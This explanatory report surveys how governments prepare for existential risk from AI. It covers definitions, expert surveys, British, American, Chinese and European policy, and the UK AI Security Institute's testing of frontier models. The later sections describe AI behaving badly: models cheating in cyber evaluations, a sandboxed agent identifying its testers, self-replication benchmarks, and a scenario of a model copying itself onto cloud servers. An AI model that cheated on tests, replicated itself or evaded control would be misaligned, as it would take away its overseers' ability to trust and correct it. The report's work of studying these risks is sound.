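# How governments have prepared for existential risk from AI: Israel, the West and elsewhere

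## The danger and what being prepared would mean

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that very capable AI systems will kill most or all people, or permanently take control of the future from humans. In 2023 hundreds of scientists and public figures signed a one-sentence statement, quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. National governments have responded with speeches, testing institutes, laws and talks with one another, though some have done much more than others. A government is prepared if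 it already has the ability to recognise, test for, prevent, respond to and coordinate on a danger before the danger occurs.

### Terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual work. (Since September 2026, the US executive branch has used the capitalised "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general.) A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time, so the models that qualify change every few months.

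Loss of control is harder to define. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety organisation Apollo Research, compared existing definitions and found no consensus. The Singapore Consensus, a 2025 document by scientists on research priorities, limits the term to cases where humans have "no clear path to regaining control". The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not require the loss to be irreversible. A US Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal seems to count any system that behaves contrary to its instructions, which would include a good deal of everyday chatbot behaviour.

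Stix and colleagues propose three degrees instead: deviation, which does some harm but is fairly easy to contain; bounded loss of control, which does great damage and can be contained only through a difficult and perhaps very costly effort; and strict loss of control, which is permanent and as severe as extinction. This report uses "loss of control" to mean a situation in which AI systems act outside anyone's control and regaining control is very costly or impossible, which excludes deviation. Loss of control in this sense need not be existential, since a country might suffer terribly and recover. An existential catastrophe also need not begin with loss of control, since people could use an AI system that follows their instructions to design a virus.

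Most harm from AI is ordinary harm, such as biased hiring software, voice-cloning fraud and job losses. These hurt people now, but courts, regulators and voters can still put much of the damage right afterwards, which nobody can do after an extinction. Many government documents on "AI preparedness" deal only with these ordinary harms, or with how fast the country can adopt the technology. Some laws also cover the wide range of harms between the ordinary and the existential. American state laws use "catastrophic risk" for mass casualties or very large damage, and the EU AI Act uses "systemic risk" for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models. Both terms are broader than existential risk, so a law can set strict rules for them and still contain little about extinction.

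### The argument and the main objection to it

The case for taking the danger seriously has four steps. Companies are trying to build AI that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work, and they may speed this up by having AI do the research. Developers train modern systems rather than programming their goals line by line, and they cannot yet reliably tell from a trained network what it will pursue in situations unlike its training. A system that pursues something its developers did not intend will usually get further if nobody can switch it off or retrain it, so it has a reason to evade their control. If it is also far more capable than the people overseeing it, it may succeed, and then nobody would be able to correct the mistake.

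None of this requires malice or consciousness in the machine. Even a modest chance of an outcome this bad justifies preparing, so the argument doesn't require certainty at each step. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the problem, summarized the argument by saying that the field is aiming at AI far smarter than all humans and "we don't know how to do that safely". According to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that researchers had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning making it act as people intend, though he rated the risk from today's models as low.

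Sceptics mostly dispute the last step. They say nobody has explained in detail how clever software would kill billions of people, so there is nothing to test. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that the claims are not falsifiable. Eric Xing, who holds doctorates in microbiology and computer science, addresses the most commonly described route, an engineered plague. He argues that designing a lethal virus would be one stage among many, and that a single misplaced piece in its assembly would make the whole thing fail. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project replies that an AI system could trick a person into doing the laboratory work.

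Xing's point is a good reason to doubt any particular story about a virus, but it is weaker against the general argument, which does not depend on one route. In the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), David Krueger, who runs a nonprofit on large-scale AI risks, describes a slower route in which people hand over more and more decisions as AI automates the economy, including decisions about whom to kill in war. Khlaaf's objection is harder to answer, because no experiment short of the catastrophe itself would settle the matter, and no one can test any of the probabilities assigned to it.

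### What systems can do in 2026

Few researchers think that superintelligence already exists. Of 103 polled by the publication Cybernews in the first nine days of October 2026, 5.9% said that it does, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian account of the poll. But frontier systems already do expert work. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model and warned that results without machine-checked proofs could contain errors. The computer scientist Dawn Song, commenting on *Pacing the Frontier*, reported that AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks of many steps by themselves, found and exploited flaws in real software in two tests, CyberGym and ExploitGym. Businesses use agents to compare insurance plans and negotiate with suppliers, though the agents make errors. In the summer, some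 700 of OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. There is less evidence of AI improving itself. Some programs propose and test changes to their own code, and some of these changes make later ones easier, but *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cautions that such results do not by themselves demonstrate a self-sustaining acceleration.

### How likely experts think it is

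The most quoted estimate comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed authors at leading AI venues four times since 2016. It asks them how likely future AI progress is to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the wording and the 2023 result. AI Impacts asked the question again in December 2024 and published the answers in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, it sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580.

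Two polls from 2026 covered AI catastrophes instead. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a standing panel of AI experts estimated the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The panel gave one estimate for slow progress, where AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, and another for rapid progress, where it matches or surpasses the best humans. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that Cybernews asked its 103 researchers about an AI catastrophe during this century.

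| Survey | Respondents | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 1,580 AI researchers analysed in the survey as a whole | Same wording | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, May–June 2026 | Standing panel of AI experts | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | Median 2% with slow progress, 10% with rapid |
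| Cybernews, October 2026 | 103 AI researchers | AI catastrophe this century | Over 40% of respondents give at least 10% |

The median in the AI Impacts survey doubled, but that probably overstates the change, because people answer such questions in round numbers and a median therefore tends to jump from 5% to 10%. The mean rose by only about two points. A better guide is the share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance, which was 51% in 2024 across three versions of the question. The median is also easy to misreport. On television Scher described the median view as "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all", but the question also covered outcomes in which people survive without power. The Forecasting Research Institute's question, by contrast, counts disasters that nine-tenths of humanity might survive and leaves out a bloodless loss of power.

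There are good reasons not to rely heavily on any of these numbers. Nine in ten of the researchers AI Impacts invited did not respond. The sample probably includes too few staff of the frontier companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its names. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns of strong framing effects, and the 2024 survey contains a large one. Respondents gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but did not give even odds that every occupation could be automated until 2098. Self-selection also matters. The audience at a Harvard event on the subject gave a mean answer of 50.5% to an adapted version of the AI Impacts question.

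*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual estimates ranging from under 0.01%, by Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, to 99.9%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, said in a September 2026 interview that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", and added that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models the AI Impacts question, but their agreement with human researchers is weak confirmation because the models learned from human writing on the subject.

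Researchers who take extinction seriously often worry more about other dangers. In the 2024 survey, 83% called AI-made false information a substantial or extreme concern, against 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals. In the Cybernews poll, the largest group, 37.9%, named malicious use by people as the main danger of the next ten years. The surveys do not show that researchers generally expect doom, but about half the respondents see at least a one-in-ten chance of it, a far higher risk than engineers would accept in a bridge or an aircraft.

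### Six functions of a prepared government

A government can prepare for the danger without first settling how likely it is. The panel's lower estimate, 2% by 2100, is roughly 1 in 3,700 a year if spread evenly. The UK's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out risks less likely than 1 in 100,000 a year, so a risk of that size would be likely enough to include. But the assessment also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, as *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) points out. The paper proposes that governments stop ranking dangers by likelihood and ask what they would need to be able to do if one occurred.

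The six functions below are this report's own scheme, which no government uses. The scheme draws mainly on Mengesha and colleagues, who list 65 separate capabilities, and partly on Stix and colleagues, who call for threat modelling, rigorous tests before deployment and emergency plans that officials can easily carry out. The six functions leave out much of that detail, but an outsider can check them against the public record.

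- Recognise: officials name the danger, keep it apart from ordinary AI harms, and give a particular office the job of watching it.
- Test: a government body has the staff, the computing power and the access to examine frontier models for dangerous abilities, preferably before release.
- Legislate: developers have a legal duty to assess and reduce extreme risks and to report serious incidents, and a regulator can check their work and punish failure.
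- Intervene: a named authority can delay, restrict or withdraw a particular model, quickly enough to matter.
- Respond: an emergency plan settles who takes charge, how to reach the companies that run large data centres, and who may order a shutdown, and officials have rehearsed it.
- Coordinate: governments have working channels to share warnings, agree on thresholds and act together.

Mengesha and colleagues describe a case that shows how the functions depend on one another, in which an unreleased frontier model copies itself onto rented cloud computers. If testers have never had access to the model, the government may first hear of the escape from the company, and without a reporting law the company may keep quiet. If officials hear of it but no statute lets them order a cloud provider to shut machines down, they can only ask. If the power exists but no plan assigns it, agencies lose hours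 working out whose job it is. If the copy is on servers abroad, none of them can shut it down unless another government helps. A government that has never recognised the danger is unlikely to have funded any of these preparations.

The same team tried to measure the effect in a pilot, rating 13 of the 65 capabilities against a library of scenarios. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 were indispensable, meaning the response would fail if any one of them were missing. Biological scenarios had far fewer indispensable capabilities, and the team judged that existing institutions could already supply part of the response to biological and cyber attacks. The researchers did the rating themselves, with at most two ratings per capability, and they say they treat the rankings as tentative. The overall pattern is still plausible, because states have spent decades building public health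 and cyber defence agencies but have nothing comparable for an AI system that nobody controls.

A government can also perform a function without doing it well. The UK recognised the danger of a pandemic and ranked pandemic influenza at the top of its risk register from 2008 to 2020, but its preparations did not anticipate a virus that people spread without symptoms.

### Four grades of commitment

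Governments say much more about AI than they do, so this reference also grades each measure on another scale of its own, from stated to funded, legally binding and actually used. For example, a minister who promises in a speech that companies will have to report serious AI incidents has stated a commitment. Such a promise is easy to make, and a successor can drop it without a vote. A budget for an office to receive the reports is better evidence, because the government could have spent the money on something else. A law that requires companies to report also binds later governments until a legislature repeals it. A fine on a company that hid an incident shows that officials will enforce the law despite lawsuits and lobbying.

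The grades measure seriousness, not usefulness. A well-funded testing institute with no legal powers may reduce the danger more than a statute that nobody enforces. Governments also do not always move up the scale in order. On 12 June 2026, for example, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models by using export controls, which were made for other purposes.

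## What governments have officially said about the danger

Ministers usually have to acknowledge a danger before they will fund a defence against it or order officials to plan for it. They can acknowledge it in a national risk register, a strategy paper, a speech or a reply to a parliamentary report, and some of these create far more work inside a government than others.

### How a danger becomes official

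Among official statements about risk, a risk register leads most directly to a plan. The UK Government's *National Risk Register* is the public version of the National Security Risk Assessment, which covers the most serious risks facing the country. Its main entries are acute risks, events severe enough to need an emergency response. Each has a scenario for planners to prepare for and a department in charge, but listing a risk does not by itself provide funding.

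Strategy papers set out what ministers want departments to achieve, often without naming a responsible office or a budget. The British government's Integrated Review of 2021 made "low-probability, catastrophic-impact threats" central to its work on national resilience. *‘Three lines of defence’ in UK risk management* (2021), a working paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that counted unaligned AI among the extreme risks, still judged British planning for such risks insufficient in a range of key areas.

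A leader's statement has no legal force, but a prime minister can set up a committee or find money within days. Parliamentary committees can do neither, although a British select committee can expect the government to reply within two months, even if only to reject its recommendations. A legislature can pass a law requiring an assessment, as the US Congress did in 2022.

### AI in the British risk registers

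AI first appeared in Britain's National Risk Register in 2023. Tech Monitor reported that the government described AI's implications as "spanning chronic and acute" and gave harmful misinformation and reduced economic competitiveness as examples. But the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, pointed out that the register did not list AI among the acute risks, for which it provides scenarios.

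The UK government now classes AI as a chronic risk, a long-term challenge that wears away at the economy, communities or national security. Its 2025 *Chronic Risks Analysis* covers 26 such risks and gives AI four pages. Their stated focus is frontier models. They discuss biased outputs, poisoned training data, privacy, disinformation, fraud, lost jobs and energy use, and for the longer term an arms race between states. A diagram adds that frontier AI may help someone design bioweapons. The four pages mention neither loss of control nor extinction, and the closest they come is a remark about AI "outpacing safety measures". They contain no budget or plan, and the analysis states that the remedies it lists "may not represent current government policy".

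One of those remedies is the government's own AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models and advises ministers. In December 2025 AISI described the danger in much stronger terms, warning that in the worst case, unintended behaviour by AI systems "could lead to catastrophic, irreversible loss of control over advanced AI systems". A peer quoted the passage in a House of Lords debate the following month, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 29th January 2026* (2026). At that point, the government's published analysis of long-term risks did not cover permanent loss of control.

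In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next National Risk Register would include loss-of-control scenarios. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, replied that the register already refers to AI as a chronic risk and that a separate AI Risk Register at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology includes loss-of-control scenarios, but he did not say whether the next national register would (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). So the British government officially recognises the danger of losing control of AI, but in one department's register rather than the one that guides national emergency planning. A Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade has since replaced that department and presumably inherited its register.

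Mengesha and colleagues argue that the government's method makes the omission almost inevitable. The National Security Risk Assessment covers only two years and requires a likelihood for every entry, but nobody has a well-founded estimate for loss of control. It also treats AI as something that makes other risks worse, not as a possible emergency in itself. Other British exercises come closer to planning for such an emergency. *AI Scenarios 2030*, by the Government Office for Science, describes five possible worlds, including one called "Take-off", but Mengesha and colleagues find that it doesn't focus on what the government would have to be able to do in them. The 2026 National Capabilities Assessment does test 23 response capabilities, but they say no government has yet seriously applied that kind of planning to AI.

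The government has some basis for its caution. The House of Lords Library, which briefs peers, describes the pathways to loss of control as theoretical and says their likelihood and impact are uncertain. That is a fair account of the evidence, though planners can write a scenario without agreeing on how likely it is.

### What the British Parliament has asked for

Parliament has mostly pressed for legislation. According to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), another peer complained in the January debate that AISI "has advisory powers only" and that the government had produced neither a consultation nor a draft of the binding regulation it promised in July 2024.

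The most detailed demands came on 14 September 2026 from the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a cross-party committee of both Houses. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) followed ten sessions of oral evidence and more than 70 written submissions. Most of it concerns discrimination, privacy and the right to a remedy, which are ordinary harms. Some of the recommendations go much further, according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*, a legal summary. The committee wants an AI Bill that would:

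- prohibit the development of very powerful AI, such as superintelligence, that may be able to evade effective human control;
- give AISI a basis in statute and oblige developers of powerful models to submit new ones to it for testing;
- create a regulator able to block the launch of a system or order its withdrawal from the market.

The first of these would be an extraordinary step for any government, and a public consultation would have to settle exactly what the ban covered. The committee did not give it much prominence. Its press release, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, gives subliminal techniques and the misuse of profiling or biometric data as examples of things to prohibit. The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, did warn in the release that "we are unprepared" for whatever AI brings, however dire.

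Nine days later Kanishka Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, wrote to the chair of a different committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", but he did not promise a bill. A reply to the human rights committee was due in mid-November, and by the end of that month the deadline had passed "with no commitments", according to the campaign group Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*. Sobel has accused ministers of lacking urgency and argued that a wait-and-see approach means noticing growing risks late, according to TRT Haber's Turkish news report *İngiliz Parlamentosu’ndan yapay zeka yasası çağrısı*.

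Individual legislators have also proposed laws on AI. Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* mentions an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, the latest in a series of private members' bills on the subject. Backbenchers introduce such bills without government backing, and few become law.

### The prime minister's warning

Ministers changed their tone at the end of November 2026. Andy Burnham, prime minister since July, told the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of the Commons committees, that AI was approaching "a dangerous tipping point". He was relying on a letter from the AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026), which his office published the same day. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* gives the main passages. AISI believed, with a good deal of uncertainty, that if development continued as it was, "AI capabilities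 could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". It added that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems, and judged that recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without people, had come much closer in recent months.

This is a warning about loss of control. The passages that Burnham and the press quoted do not mention extinction, and he told the committee that the outlook was not "all doom". Unlike most such statements, his came with a person in charge and some funding. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, and the Budget had added £500 million for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. Apart from the testing, these are ordinary cyber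 security measures, and Downing Street did not say how much of the money would go to testing.

The plan is the weakest part. Burnham wants the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". At home, his office announced a review of departments' cyber defences after a suspected AI-assisted attack on the work and pensions ministry, and promised to pass a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. These measures are sensible responses to attacks by people using AI, but they don't settle what officials would do about a system nobody controlled. The announcement also contained no AI bill of the kind the human rights committee wanted.

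Later that week Times Radio asked Narayan about an expert who lay awake over the possibility of human extinction. "I'm incredibly worried about it," he replied, according to LBC's *AI minister says he’s worried about risk of human extinction*. He quickly turned to another worry, that Britain would again depend on technology built elsewhere, and argued for building AI at home. His answer on the radio is weak evidence of government policy.

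### The United States: an assessment ordered by law

The United States responded more formally, with legislation. Senators introduced the *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* in June of that year, and Congress later passed it with support from both parties. The Act defines existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction" (quoted in Pielke, *Global Existential Risks*). A world in which people survived but had permanently lost power to machines would fall outside that definition. It could still count as a global catastrophic risk, the Act's second category, which covers events that would significantly harm or set back human civilisation.

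The Act required the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of both kinds of risk over the next 30 years. They gave the work to a research centre that the think tank RAND runs for the department. RAND (2024) examined AI together with five other hazards: nuclear war, severe pandemics, supervolcanoes, fast and extreme climate change, and collisions with asteroids or comets. This put AI on an official American list of threats to civilisation, alongside hazards that governments have studied for decades.

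The researchers considered several ways AI could lead to catastrophe. The report's contents list at Policy Commons, a library of policy documents, includes nuclear war, pandemics, environmental damage, and the disruption of government, the economy and critical infrastructure. It also has headings for "Global Human Disempowerment", which comes close to a permanent loss of control, and for the uncertainty and timing of the risk. RAND concluded that global catastrophic risk across all six hazards had been rising in recent years and would probably rise further in the coming decade, according to its newsletter of 31 October 2024, archived by Political Emails. The researchers did not expect supervolcanoes, asteroids or comets to add to the risk, so the increase must come from some or all of the other four hazards, including AI.

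The newsletter went out five days before the election that returned Donald Trump to the presidency, so acting on the assessment fell to an administration that had not commissioned it. Officials were required to make the assessment and did so, but the requirement placed no obligation on the companies building AI.

### China: loss of control as a matter for emergency planners

Chinese leaders have talked about AI in the language of emergency management. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) collects the main texts. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, that China should "establish systems for technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response" for AI. Two months earlier, the National Emergency Response Plan had listed "artificial intelligence security" incidents alongside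 earthquakes and infectious diseases among the areas that need monitoring and prevention. The British register has no comparable entry among its acute risks.

The AI Safety Governance Framework has the clearest wording on loss of control. TC260, a national standards committee, publishes it with China's computer emergency response team. Version 2.0, from September 2025, added "prevent loss of control" as a governance principle and called for more consensus on tackling loss-of-control risks together. The Framework also covers the spread of biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber weapons. It is not binding, but TC260 bases technical standards on it, so its language may later appear in stricter documents.

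Zhang and colleagues conclude from the emergency plan that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic risks. That seems to read a little too much into the plan, because a reference to AI security could as easily mean a data breach as an AI system escaping its developers' control. They themselves find that existing Chinese regulation mainly targets harmful content and conventional security problems. The Framework supports their conclusion better, because in it the committee explicitly wrote about losing control of AI.

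### Europe and Canada

In her State of the Union address of September 2023, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen read the European Parliament a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI, which scientists and public figures had issued that year. Official texts since then have been more technical. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, treats loss of control as one of four risks that need special attention, along with weapons of mass destruction, sophisticated cyber-attacks and harmful manipulation. In Zhang and colleagues' summary, loss of control in the code means that humans cannot reliably direct or shut down a system, which could be much less severe than extinction. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies must still comply with the law behind it.

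In April 2026, a witness told a Canadian Senate committee that the federal government should recognise superintelligence as a national and global threat and ban its development, partly to prevent human extinction (The Wire Report, *Feds must ban development of superintelligence to prevent democratic erosion*, 2026). Such testimony can put an idea on the agenda, but it doesn't commit the Canadian government to anything.

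### How strong the commitments are

Officials have used the word "extinction" mainly in speeches and interviews, except in the American Act. The texts that civil servants work from refer to loss of control or something milder. The table grades government statements and leaves out parliamentary committees and their witnesses, who cannot commit a government.

| Official text or statement | Decisive words | Danger meant | Grade |
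|---|---|---|---|
| UK *Chronic Risks Analysis*, 2025 | "outpacing safety measures" | Milder harms, plus misuse for bioweapons | Stated |
| UK AI Risk Register, as Jarvis described it in 2026 | "AI-loss-of control scenarios" | Loss of control | Stated |
| Burnham, November 2026 | "humans must always retain control" | Loss of control | Funded, in part |
| Narayan, December 2026 | "incredibly worried" | Extinction | Stated |
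| US Act, 2022 | "would result in human extinction" | Extinction, and lesser catastrophes | Legally binding on officials; assessment carried out |
| China's National Emergency Response Plan, 2025 | "artificial intelligence security" | Unspecified | Stated |
| China's Framework 2.0, 2025 | "prevent loss of control" | Loss of control | Stated |
| Von der Leyen, September 2023 | "the risk of extinction from AI" | Extinction | Stated |

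## Government institutes that test frontier models

The British prime minister's warning in November 2026 drew on the work of the AI Security Institute (AISI), which had spent three years examining AI models. AISI runs its own tests, often before a model is released to the public, so ministers don't have to rely only on what companies tell them. Britain has gone further in testing than in any other part of its preparedness, but AISI has no legal power over the companies whose models it tests.

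### From taskforce to institute

In 2023 the British government set up a taskforce on foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. That November it turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, which it renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, chaired the taskforce and then the institute. According to progress reports on its blog, the institute had taken on 23 researchers in about four months and begun testing unreleased models by February 2024.

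In mid-2026 AISI said it had £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff, as well as policy and operations teams. It also has priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing power. In an August 2026 job advertisement, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, AISI describes itself as the world's largest and best-funded team working on the risks of advanced AI. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that AISI has drawn leading technical people into government even though it pays less than the companies do.

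AISI studies misuse, such as help with cyber-attacks, as well as whether models behave as intended and whether people can keep control of those that don't. Its listed research areas include whether AI systems can do their own AI research, copy themselves, manipulate people and evade human control, all of which matter directly to existential risk. On this report's scale of commitment, AISI is funded and used.

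### One evaluation, step by step

AISI's test of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra shows how an evaluation works. OpenAI gave the institute a version of the model before launch, and AISI tested it from 10 to 13 November 2026, according to Diario TI's Spanish-language report *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. Unlike ordinary customers, AISI can test a model with the developer's filters against cyber misuse switched off, to find out what the model can do, including tasks the filters would block in the public version.

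The test was a cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model tries to break into. AISI spent five months building the range, called Zero Energy, with the American security company SpecterOps. It imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Most ranges contain a deliberate weakness for the model to find, but Zero Energy has none. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design and did not find a complete route to the target. The model started with a connection to the network but no login details, and had to obtain the credentials of the research section's main administrator without being told how.

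GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the earlier GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its runs that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from July, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 of computing per run, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI had expected no public model to complete the range in 2026.

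The result is striking, but it is far from proof that the model could break into any well-defended company. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the main limits. Nobody was defending the network, one important Windows protection was off, and the software lacked recent security updates. The network was small, with no cloud services and no real users. A configuration mistake also let the models reach internal systems from the start. But AISI believes that more computing power, better supporting software or a human helper could improve the results, which it described as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

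The institutes report their findings to the developer and to officials, and later publish some of them. AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote their letter to the prime minister on 29 November. Two days later AISI published its account of the range, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), and the NCSC published advice alongside it. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thought it possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into some British organisations by themselves. He told organisations to treat any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier as out of date, and to install security updates on exposed systems within hours rather than days.

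By then OpenAI had launched the model, in mid-November, with its safeguards on. The visible official response was advice to people who might be attacked, and it placed no obligation on OpenAI.

### Where the chain can break

The first weak point is access to models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model and depends on the laboratories' goodwill. They add that its way of working has been under threat. A company expecting an embarrassing result could refuse, or send the model too late for a proper examination. In ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactic, argues that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country. The human rights committee's proposal to oblige developers to submit powerful models would partly achieve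 this.

A legal order, however, might give AISI access to a model without the willing help of the company's engineers. AISI collaborates voluntarily with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and through such arrangements its staff have attacked the companies' internal monitoring systems to test them. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grow. The obvious compromise is a legal duty that applies when cooperation fails, leaving the present arrangements in place for companies that already take part.

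Short testing windows are another difficulty. Four days was long enough to test GPT-6.2 Astra because testers can run many copies at once. But a typical successful run by GPT-6 Astra lasted nearly two days, so a team with four days would have had little chance to use the results of one run to design another. AISI has also found that an agent's apparent ability changes when testers let it use more computing power. A test that is short or limits computing power is therefore more likely to miss a dangerous ability than to report one that isn't there, so ministers should give less weight to a clean result after four days than to an alarming one.

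The model's own behavior may also make test results unreliable. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. In an earlier exercise, researchers put an AI agent in a sandbox, a sealed test environment, and tried to hide where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name and worked out who one of its human operators was. A system that knows it is being tested could behave better than it would elsewhere, and testers would struggle to notice.

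Even after a long and honest test, the company decides whether to launch the model. OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra met the "critical" cyber threshold in its own safety framework and set out the safeguards it thought necessary. If AISI had judged those safeguards inadequate, it could have told OpenAI, ministers and the public, but it could not have stopped the launch.

This system only partly covers two kinds of model. The first is open models, whose developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained network. Anyone can then run a copy, and nobody can recall those copies. In a 2026 comparison, AISI found that two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months before them. Haigh expects abilities like those in the Zero Energy test to reach open models during 2027. The second kind is models that their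 developers haven't released. Companies now do much of their AI research with AI, and a test just before public release comes too late if the danger arises while the developer is using the model for that research.

According to *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026), AISI published non-binding technical guidance in October 2026 for developers on gaps that appear while they train and evaluate models. 10 Downing Street has also promised that AISI will publish details of new international standards, which are not binding on companies either, before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

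### What the cyber tests have found

AISI's longest record is in cyber security, where it uses 95 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, along with the ranges. On the expert tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had an average pass rate of 71.4% and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. GPT-5.4 averaged 52.4%. The gap between the top two is too small to mean much, but both were well ahead of the next-best models.

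The best-known range before Zero Energy was The Last Ones, which requires a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 followed with 2 of 10. Tech Jack Solutions, a technology site, later reported 6 of 10 for Mythos and 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5, but it could not confirm those figures with AISI. Ten attempts are too few to rank models that score so closely, but they are enough to establish that a model can complete the whole attack. About seven months later, two models could reliably defeat a much harder network.

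AISI also tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete alone. It first found that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and the strongest models since then have improved faster still. These findings were part of the evidence behind Burnham's warning. The measurements come from a narrow set of tasks, so they are a poor guide to how fast AI is improving in general.

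The cyber tests are mostly relevant to misuse by people, because a model that breaks into a network at a tester's request is still following instructions. They also matter for loss of control, because a system that had escaped its developers' control would need these skills to keep them from regaining it.

### What the tests say about control

The most direct measure of such an escape is RepliBench, a set of tests that AISI published in 2025. It separately tests the abilities a model would need to replicate itself, such as obtaining money and computers, copying its own weights, and keeping the copy running. The strongest model in the first round, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of success within ten tries on 15 of 20 groups of tasks. According to AISI's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, the success rate on its self-replication tests rose from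 5% for 2023 models to 60% for 2025 models.

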